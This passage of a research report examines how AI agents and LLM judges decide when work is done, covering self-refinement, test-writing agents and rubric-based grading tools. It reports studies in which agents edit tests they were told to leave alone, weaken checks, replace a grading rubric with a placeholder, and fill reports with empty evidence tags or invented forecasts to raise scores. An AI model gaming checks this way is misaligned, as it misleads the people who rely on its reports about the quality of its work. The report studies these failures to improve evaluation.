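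An agent could test a doubtful item in its own checklist before using it by seeing whether different judges agree on it. On IFEval, removing the items with the most disagreement reduced self-preference. Judges would probably disagree on "Is the split fair?" but should agree on "Do the shares add up to 100.00?"

Rewriting doesn't always work. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running systems that rewrite their own prompts to score better with an LLM judge. On a code-quality task, the judge tended to give 4s and 5s out of 5, above the reference scores. Wahi attributes this leniency to clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments, which can hide serious faults in what the code does. Six rounds of rewriting the judge's rubric brought gains that soon levelled off, and only a fixed order for the judge's output helped reliably. The report comes from one engineer's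 own systems, and a model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code collections. (Anthropic has also had trouble with lenient evaluators, which the next section covers.)

### Scores that rise while the work does not

In a loop like Self-Refine, the judge's feedback guides the next draft, so any error in the judge's standard affects the work. Pan, He and colleagues tested this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), using 23 real college application essays. One model acted as both author and judge and revised each essay five times. The judge scored grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality from 1 to 10. Three people also graded each version with the same rubric, and no grader saw more than one version of the same essay.

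With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the items most open to interpretation, people saw no improvement after the first revision, or saw the essay get worse.

With GPT-4, the problem was milder. Its scores were still inflated, but the human ratings eventually rose too.

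Pan and colleagues also had a second copy of the judge grade each essay without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The researchers suggest that the author and judge exploit the same shortcuts because they are the same model. But the second copy was also that model and did not inflate its scores, so the shared conversation seems to be necessary for the inflation. When the author and judge saw different amounts of the earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant, though with only 23 essays in each setting, this does not show that the gap had closed.

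#### Why choosing the best score inflates it

Scores can rise without any shared shortcuts if an agent keeps the draft that scores highest. Suppose every draft is equally good, and the judge's score is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The best of $n$ scores is too high by 1 unless all $n$ errors are negative, so its expected error is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^n}\right) - \frac{1}{2^n} = 1 - 2^{\,1-n}$$

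The agent would report no improvement with one draft, an improvement of 0.5 points with two, and 0.97 points with six, but a person grading the chosen draft would see none. Pan and colleagues' loop always kept the newest draft, so this effect doesn't explain their result, but it applies to any agent that revises until the score is high enough.

#### What later work adds

Studies since 2024 have found similar gaps in other kinds of work, though none covered here repeats the essay experiment with human raters and a current model. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) gives an example of revision with no check on whether each new version is better. The answers grew longer, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. Improvement was steadier when a judge compared the two latest versions and revision stopped once the new one was no better. A model's general preference for its own text can skew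 a score, but it can't favour either version in this comparison, because the same model wrote both. The comparison can still miss a fault that both versions share.

The gap also appears when the score comes from a measurement. *SpecBench* (2026) reprints an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, in which agents repeatedly optimised code. On a set of programs for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the score the agent was working towards without improving performance on the real task, compared with 46.8% on a set of algorithm problems. The researchers supplied the scores, so these figures don't measure the quality of agents' own criteria.

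An optimiser can improve its score by removing the criteria. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, a model rewriting a code judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to the reference scores replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for everything. Because the judge's earlier ratings had been too high, the 3s reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder.

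Skalnes and colleagues' editing experiment was a milder case, since answers revised to meet a model's rubric barely improved by the physicians'.

### What happens when the work fails

An agent whose work fails one of its own criteria can fix the work, change the criterion, waive the failure and submit anyway, or stop and report the problem. Any of these can be right or wrong, as the bill-splitter example shows.

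| Response | Right when | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the work | The function loses a cent and the test checks the sum. | The function is correct and the test demands equal shares. |
| Change the test | The test demands equal shares. | The test checks the sum and the function loses a cent. |
| Waive the failure | The test fails because a software package is missing. | The failure comes from the function. |
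| Stop and report | The agent can't tell who should pay the odd cent, and it matters. | The request already contains the answer. |

Changing code to pass a test damages correct code if the test is wrong. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect, uneditable tests and found that even recent models often changed correct programs to satisfy them. Agents can also do this with tests they wrote themselves, as the self-evaluation system with the header bug did in a few of its repairs.

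#### A validator that doubts its own test

A system published in June 2026 gives the decision to a separate agent. Chen, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution*, a different team from the other Chens in this report, call it icat-agent. It works in five steps:

1. A checker decides whether the issue names the faulty file and function, describes a fix and explains how to reproduce the bug. If anything is missing, an Explorer agent searches the code first.
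2. A Validator agent writes reproduction tests and runs them on the buggy code. It keeps revising them until at least one fails.
3. A Patch Editor agent works in parallel on a patch. It learns whether the patch passes and what may have caused a failure, but never sees the test code.
4. The Validator also runs existing tests to check that the patch has not broken anything else.
5. If patches keep failing in the same way, the Validator considers whether its own test is wrong and may revise it.

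In one issue from the flipt project, the Validator's test replaced a whole block of configuration settings, which discarded a default value the program needed. After several patches failed, the Validator noticed the mistake and corrected the test. If the test had been frozen, as tests are in ExecCritic, it would have kept rejecting correct patches.

Under its instructions, the Validator must make tests more thorough and never weaken them to let a failing patch pass. But correcting a wrong expectation can look much like weakening a right one. Suppose the Validator for the bill-splitter correctly requires the shares to add up to 100.00, and the Patch Editor returns three equal shares every time. After the third failure, the Validator might decide it was too strict about rounding and allow a difference of one cent. The faulty patch would then pass because the Validator had dropped a valid check.

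How much repeated failure says about the test depends on why the patches fail. Let $w$ be the initial probability that the test is wrong and rejects everything, and let $q$ be the probability that a correct test rejects a patch. If the patches fail independently, then after $n$ failures the probability that the test is wrong is

$$P = \frac{w}{w + (1-w)\,q^n}$$

If $w$ is 20%, three failures on an easy issue, where half of all patches are wrong, raise the probability that the test is wrong to 67%. The Validator then has good reason to check the test. On a hard issue, where 90% of patches are wrong, three failures raise the probability only to 26%. If every patch repeats the same misreading, the second and third failures add almost no evidence, however easy the issue is.

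Before changing a test, the Validator therefore needs a reason that doesn't come from the failures, such as a sentence in the issue or the way existing code uses the function. It had one in the flipt case, because the lost default value was a fault in the test. The Validator also adapts its tests when a patch changes how a function is called, which is riskier because other code may still call it the old way.

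With GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, icat-agent resolved 67.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 61.1% for Claude Code and 59.1% for mini-SWE-agent. These scores are for whole systems, so they don't show how much the Validator's revisions to its own checks contributed, or how often those revisions removed a valid check. Yu and colleagues' comparison of editable and fixed tests remains the best evidence that revising one's own tests can help.

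#### How often agents change tests instead of code

The most direct measurements come from tests that the agent did not write. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the request, so an agent could pass only by violating its instructions. The prompt told the agent not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed.

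When the altered SWE-bench tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 about 50% and o3 49%. When a single expected value was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of short programming problems.

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder relied mainly on editing the tests in more than 79% of their passes on the contradictory tests. That would mean Opus 4.1 edited the tests in roughly 40% of the tasks. OpenAI's models more often left the tests alone and wrote code that satisfied them without fulfilling the request.

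These rates are a poor guide to ordinary work because every task was impossible and the tests were wrong. An agent that changed a faulty test to match the request had correctly identified the fault, though it didn't have permission to make the change.

When agents can pass the tests honestly, they seem to tamper with them much less. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) followed four coding agents through 504 steps of work that called for new tests, and the agents edited test files in 445 of them. The researcher found no tests that agents had marked to be skipped, and no case where the code passed the agent's tests but failed the original ones. In real projects, Qi and colleagues found that of the 472 speed-up changes that touched tests, only 3 removed any, though many adapted existing ones.

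None of these studies measures how often agents weaken tests they wrote themselves. Finished patches can't show this either, because an agent may delete or rewrite a test before finishing. But many of the tests that Goel and colleagues examined were written after the last necessary change to the code, so they had little chance to fail and lead to a fix.

#### Stopping to report

Giving the agent an explicit way to stop can greatly reduce this behaviour. Zhong and colleagues told agents they could end a run by submitting a phrase asking for human help. GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option slightly lowered performance on the normal benchmark, presumably because agents sometimes gave up on tasks they could have solved.

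Instructions also made a large difference on short problems with contradictory tests, where GPT-5 passed 92% under one of the looser prompts and 1% under a prompt to stop and explain any flawed test. On SWE-bench tasks, a similar change in wording lowered its pass rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate across models from 80% to 83% on ordinary tasks and from 33% to 38% on impossible ones.

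An agent can also submit its work and disclose the failure, which suits a user who is away and would rather come back to unfinished work than to nothing. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, one agent reported that its own tests failed because a package was missing. In another run, an agent called OpenCode reported that its one test had passed, but its code failed all three hidden tests.

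## Who writes the definition of done in the systems people use?

In several tools released in May and June 2026, the user defines "done" by writing a rubric or a condition. A model checks the agent's work against it after each attempt, and the agent keeps working until the model judges that it has finished. In other systems, models write the criteria as well as check the work, sometimes from a single sentence.

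### When the user writes the criteria

Outcomes is a feature of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. The user describes the task and supplies a rubric, which is required according to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*. The agent works from the description. When it finishes a draft, the service starts a grader, a second agent with the same model and tools. The grader reads the rubric and the finished files, but not the first agent's reasoning, and gives a verdict on each rubric item. If any item fails, the first agent receives the explanation and revises its work, and a new grader checks the next draft from scratch.

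In *Outcomes*, a guide in Anthropic's developer cookbook, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) ran this loop on a one-page brief about the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The task listed seven topics, including "named-operator economics". The rubric was much stricter. For that topic, it required a publicly traded charging company's net profit or loss from its most recent annual or quarterly report, with a citation to the filing on the US regulator's website.

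The first draft failed on two of the seven topics. It gave no figure for demand charges, which are utilities' fees for peak power use, and it cited a news site for the loss at EVgo, a charging company. The second draft cited a press release that EVgo had filed with the regulator, and the grader rejected that too. The third draft cited the annual report and passed, 13 minutes after the start.

Both rejections depended on distinctions that the user had thought of in advance. Nowicki and Bhat point out that both drafts would have passed if graded against the task description alone. They also warn that a grader tends to approve everything unless the rubric requires it to produce evidence. If an item asks only whether the brief covers demand charges, the grader can find a paragraph on them and stop there.

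Even with their strict rubric, the grader marked two items as met that the final brief appears to fail. The first required the most recent report. The brief gives EVgo's loss for 2024, but the log dates the run to 6 May 2026, and US-listed companies report every quarter, so a later report must have been available. The second required each quoted passage to support its claim, but the passage quoted for EVgo's loss is only the heading of a financial table, without the figure.

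Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (19 May 2026) reports an improvement in task success of up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop, and gains of 8.4% on Word documents and 10.1% on PowerPoint files. These are the company's own figures, and the announcement does not describe the tasks or identify who wrote the rubrics. A rubric that resembled the benchmark's scoring would have given the agent part of the answer, as the hidden tests did in TDFlow.

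#### Goal commands

The coding agents Claude Code (from Anthropic) and Codex (from OpenAI) both have a `/goal` command. Claude Code added it on 11 May 2026, according to a blog post by Inventive HQ. The Codex version left its experimental stage ten days later, according to the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026).

In Claude Code, the user types a completion condition of up to 4,000 characters, such as "all tests in test/auth pass", and the agent treats it as its instruction. After each turn, a small, fast model checks the conversation against the condition and labels the condition met, not yet met or impossible. The model also gives a reason, which guides the next turn. Anthropic recommends having the user define success so that Claude doesn't decide for itself what is "good enough" and stop too early.

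The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate. But a condition about tests leaves much of the definition to whoever writes the tests. If the user of the bill-splitter asks for all tests to pass, and the only test is one the agent wrote to check for three equal shares, the evaluator will see a passing test and end the run. Anthropic suggests adding constraints, for example that no other test file may change. That would stop the agent from weakening existing tests, but it would not add the missing check on the total.

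In Codex, the model that did the work also decides whether the goal has been met. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* requires the model to first check the goal against evidence such as changed files, test results and measurements. One sample goal is for 95% of requests to a checkout system to finish within 120 milliseconds while the correctness tests still pass. The agent has to continue if it only gets the time down from 180 to 135 milliseconds, or if it reaches 110 but breaks a correctness test.

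OpenAI also applies goals to research. In its example, Codex tried to reproduce a paper on hedging financial risk with neural networks. The goal was to attempt every headline result where possible and to write a report that separated exact reproductions from approximations and from claims Codex could not check. The paper did not include its random seeds or trained models, so an exact repeat was impossible, and OpenAI describes the result as partial and approximate. If the goal had been only "reproduce the paper", Codex would have had to decide whether a close match counted.

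Users who struggle to write a goal can ask Codex to draft one for them to review. OpenAI's *Prompting* suggests having Codex interview the user first. An interview could bring out a requirement the user forgot to mention, such as covering the whole bill. It is less likely to help with preferences the user hasn't formed yet, which *AcCoRD* treats as impossible to elicit with direct questions.

#### LangChain's rubrics

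LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, added a similar feature in June 2026. *Introducing Rubrics* (Seshadri and Runkle, 2026) describes a grader that receives the user's checklist and the full record of the agent's work. The developer chooses the grader's model and can give the grader tools.

In their example, the user asks for a function that finds the duplicates in a list. The checklist has two items: the function must have the right name and accept a list, and it must pass a set of tests the grader can run. The first version failed one test because it crashed when the list contained other lists, and the second version passed. Neither the request nor the checklist mentions lists inside lists, so that part of the definition of done appeared only in the tests.

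| | Outcomes | Claude Code goals | Codex goals | LangChain rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User supplies | Task and rubric | One condition | One goal | Request and checklist |
| Who decides | New grader each round, same model as the agent | Small separate model | The working model | Separate grader, model chosen by the developer |
| Evidence available | Finished files and the agent's tools, but not its reasoning | The conversation only | The conversation, files and tools | Full record, plus any tools supplied |
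| What else ends the loop | A limit of 3 rounds (the user can set up to 20), a rubric that doesn't fit the task, an interruption | An "impossible" verdict, several turns without tool use, some errors, the user | A spending limit, an obstacle that needs the user, the user | A round limit, failure, a grader error |

Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that Anthropic and OpenAI had shipped the same command days apart but reached different conclusions about who declares the work done. Claude Code's evaluator did not do the work, but it sees only what the agent displayed. Codex can reopen a file or rerun a test, but it judges its own work in the conversation where it did that work, and Khullar and colleagues found models more lenient in that setting.

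Outcomes and LangChain can both give a separate judge access to evidence, but only LangChain's grader reads the whole record of the work. In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, scores were inflated when the judge could see the conversation and stayed close to human scores when it couldn't, which supports the Outcomes design. No study covered here compares the four systems directly. Brownell thinks such loops suit work with a checkable end, like migrations, and that a person should make the decision if the work calls for design judgement.

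### When the model writes a rubric for itself

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, from 2025, has the model write the criteria. For web applications built from scratch, it suggests telling the model to create a rubric with five to seven categories for a "world-class" app, without showing it to the user. The model then works on its answer internally and starts again if the result falls short of top marks in any category. OpenAI repeats the advice in a short guide to coding with GPT-5.

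The prompting guide's only evidence is that early users found such prompts improved output quality. This is plausible, but the rubric may be helping more as a plan than as a test. Yu and colleagues found that most of the benefit of writing tests first came from thinking before coding, and RubricBench found that models judged answers only slightly better with rubrics they had written themselves. The model also marks its own work in the same reply.

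When the rubric is hidden, the user can't remove an unwanted item or add a missing one. The same guide also offers a prompt for agents that should work with few interruptions, which instructs the model to make reasonable assumptions without asking and to document them for the user to read afterwards. With that prompt, the user of the bill-splitter could at least find out that the model had read "fairly" as "equally", which a hidden rubric would not show them.

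### From one sentence to a specification

In March 2026, Anthropic published a developer's account of a harness that builds whole applications from requests of one to four sentences. Three Claude agents share the work: a planner, a builder and an evaluator. The builder works on one feature per sprint.

1. The planner expands the request into a full product specification.
2. Before each sprint, the builder proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. The developer calls the result a sprint contract.
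3. The builder writes the code, checks it and hands it over.
4. The evaluator operates the running application through a browser, as a user would, and tests the behaviour listed in the contract. It also grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed minimum, the sprint fails and the builder gets detailed feedback.

The developer told the planner to leave out detailed technical decisions, because an early mistake would spread through everything built on it. The resulting feature descriptions were too broad for an agent to test, and the contracts were meant to add the testable detail.

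Agreeing on criteria before writing code keeps the builder from basing them on what it has already built. ExecCritic's frozen tests do something similar, but the agent that repairs the code has no part in writing them. In this system, the builder makes the first proposal. If it reads "fairly" as "equally", the misreading becomes part of the contract unless the evaluator, which is also Claude, notices it in the proposal.

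#### What the developer wanted and what the agents built

The developer asked for a tool for making retro video games, with a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that represent characters and objects), behaviours for the game's entities and a playable test mode. The developer expected to build a level from its parts and then press play.

For comparison, a single agent received the same request. Its application looked right at first, but it wasted much of the screen, and the game did not work. Characters appeared but did not respond to input, because the code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game.

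The planner turned the sentence into 16 features spread over ten sprints. Besides what the developer had asked for, they included animation, sound and music, ready-made behaviours, an AI assistant for drawing sprites and designing levels, and a way to export games and share them by link. The contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria, all for the level editor.

The most important difference from the single agent's version was that the resulting game was playable. The sprite editor was also more complete and the layout more sensible. According to the developer, the evaluator worked through each contract's criteria and reported faults in enough detail for the builder to fix them without further investigation.

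Some of what the developer wanted still went unchecked. The application did not make clear that a user should create sprites and entities before filling a level, and the single agent's version had the same fault. The developer saw this as a weakness in the model's product intuition, which would affect the planner and the evaluator as much as the builder. In test mode, a character that jumped onto a platform overlapped with it, and a wall too high to jump blocked the way through a level. The developer also found small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features that the evaluator had not tested thoroughly. Better criteria might have prevented the confusing order of steps, but catching the nested bugs needed more thorough testing.

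The extra features are harder to classify. The developer had told the planner to be ambitious and look for places to add AI, so the AI assistant came from a standing instruction, not from a misreading of the request. The developer liked the assistant and found that it sped up the work. Someone else who typed the same request would never have seen that instruction and might have preferred a smaller, cheaper program. For that person, the assistant or the shareable links could be invented requirements, each adding criteria to meet and pay for.

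#### Tuning the evaluator to one person's judgement

In early runs, the evaluator would find a real fault, reason that it was minor, and approve the work. It also tested superficially. The developer read its logs, looked for verdicts they disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions to address them. After several rounds, the developer found its grading reasonable. The developer says it was much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

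An earlier experiment with web page designs used the same approach. The developer wrote four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and gave the first two more weight because Claude already did well on the other two. The developer then used scored examples to teach the evaluator their preferences. The builder also received the criteria, and its first designs, made before any feedback, were better than those from a run without the criteria.

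The wording of the criteria affected the designs in ways the developer had not expected. For example, a phrase about the best designs being "museum quality" made the designs look more alike. The evaluator was trained on the developer's taste but did not reliably pick the developer's favourite. Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, yet the developer regularly preferred a design from the middle of a run to the final one.

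#### Cost, and what a newer model made unnecessary

The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. The developer did not give a single agent the same budget. That would have paid for about 20 attempts, and at least one might have produced a working game. The planner's specification, the separate evaluator and the extra computation also changed along with the contracts, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the contracts.

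The first version ran on Claude Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.6 came out, the developer tried removing parts of the harness one at a time and dropped the sprints, since the newer model could work coherently for hours without them. The evaluator now ran only after the builder had finished the whole application. The developer kept the planner because without it the builder started work with no specification and produced fewer features.

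Removing the sprints also removed the contracts negotiated before each one, so the planner's specification became more important in defining what counted as done. In a run that built a music production program in four hours for about $124, the evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls, although the specification required both features. In the next round, it found that the record button did not capture sound. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator was less useful for judging the music's quality.

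The developer concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only for work the current model can't do reliably alone. These runs fit that conclusion, but the evidence is one developer's account of a few projects, not a controlled trial. The developer, who works for the company that sells the model, also designed the harness, adjusted the evaluator to match their own judgement and assessed the results.

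### How the Claude Code team checks its code

*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, November 2026) reports Anthropic's own figure that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. People can't check every change at this scale, so Osmani recommends three kinds of test that are harder for an agent to pass with faulty work.

End-to-end tests check a complete task, such as adding an item to a cart and paying for it, in the running program. Osmani prefers them to unit tests, which can pass while the feature is broken because neither the agent nor the test covers the full task. An agent's rubric can also be a list of the program's features, written from the user's point of view with the expected results.

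Property tests, which Luu tried on Zstd, check a general rule on thousands of generated inputs. Osmani's examples include the rule that an account balance can never be negative. Differential tests compare an old and a new version of a system on the same inputs, as Qi and colleagues did with speed-ups. Osmani advises keeping a list of approved changes so that intended differences don't count as bugs.

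Each kind of test takes some choices away from the agent. A property test supplies inputs the agent might not have thought of, and a differential test takes its expected results from the old system. But somebody still has to choose the property, and the original bill-splitter would pass the rule "all shares are equal" on every input. An end-to-end test could go wrong in the same way if the agent wrote it from the same reading of the request.

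Osmani repeats Anthropic's claim that using a separate grader improved results by up to 10 points, and attributes the figure to internal tests on generating structured files. This is the same result as in the Outcomes announcement, so Osmani's account adds no independent support.

### A metric that grows from ten examples

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026; a different team from the other Zhangs in this report) describes user-written rubrics in Outcomes as a manual substitute for a missing metric. The paper's system, Double Ratchet, is meant to automate that manual work. It improves an agent by writing and revising "skills" (stored instructions for future tasks) while also developing the metric that grades the agent's practice.

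The metric consists of small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of fault, such as a program that crashes or a report with an uncited claim. People supply ten examples with reference answers. A model compares sample outputs with those answers and labels them as passes or failures. In each round, the system does the following:

1. It looks for labelled failures that the current metric passes, and for unlabelled outputs on which the detectors disagree or give no verdict.
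2. It groups these by type of fault and writes a new detector for any type that recurs. The detector must catch at least half of its group and raise no alarm on work known to be good.
3. It tries different combinations of detectors and keeps the best.
4. It retires detectors that contribute nothing.

The score for a combination $e$ is

$$S(e) = A_{\text{dev}}(e)\cdot A_{\text{train}}(e)^{w} - \lambda\, C(e)$$

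$A_{\text{dev}}$ is how often the metric agrees with the labels on the ten examples, and $A_{\text{train}}$ is how often it agrees with the majority of detectors on unlabelled work. $C$ is the size of the combination, and $w$ and $\lambda$ are small constants. The second factor penalises a metric that fits the ten examples but behaves erratically elsewhere. But if none of the ten examples shows a bill-splitter losing a cent, a detector for that fault can't raise $A_{\text{dev}}$, so the system is unlikely to adopt it.

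#### Results

Zhang and colleagues compared Double Ratchet with the same skill-writing system given the true grades, or the best available rubric, for its practice tasks. The improvement under the evolved metric was 106% of the improvement under the supplied one on short Python problems, 110% on database queries and 88% on writing reports. The figures above 100% are within the noise, since each test set had only 40 to 48 tasks and the researchers ran each experiment three times.

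These percentages are weaker evidence for the metric than they seem, because practice apparently improved the skills whether or not the metric worked. On database queries, the metric agreed with the true results only 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the agent still improved as much as it did with the true grades. Zhang and colleagues explain that the agent drew its skills from the error messages of failed attempts, which are useful even when the pass-or-fail label is wrong. When they removed the safeguards that tied the metric to the ten examples, it passed 94% to 100% of attempts on the report task, yet the agents scored as well as before.

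In the database task, small detectors were also better at finding queries that would not run than queries that returned the wrong values. With an early prompt, most failures were queries that would not run, and the metric matched the true results 85% of the time. After the researchers gave the agent a fuller description of the database, most of the remaining failures were queries that ran but returned the wrong values, and agreement fell to 50%. An agent's own tests also tend to miss this second kind of failure.

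#### When the agent exploited the report rubric

For reports, even the comparison system had only an imperfect rubric. It rewarded tags linking figures to their evidence, and with the evolved skills, the agent began writing the tag in place of the number. About 30% of the tags had no value beside them. The skills also led the agent to invent confident forecasts, which the rubric's style criteria rewarded. The rubric score rose by 0.26, but a separate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the original reports in 88% of the pairs it decided.

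The researchers added a detector for tags without numbers and rewrote the feedback the agent received. The share of tags without numbers fell to about 1%, but the judge's verdicts hardly changed. The judge was penalizing reports for using the tags at all, although the task required them. The researchers then explained the required format to the judge and had it compare the same reports again. The table shows how often the evolved reports won.

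| | Original judge | Judge told about the format |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the repair | 12.6% | 77.0% |

The gain from 51.5% to 77.0% is good evidence that the repair improved the reports, because the judge had the same instructions for both scores. The 77% is a less reliable measure of overall quality, because the researchers revised those instructions after seeing verdicts that went against their system. Their reason was sound, since the first judge was penalising something the task required. But that requirement could not be inferred from the reports, so someone who knew it had to write it down.
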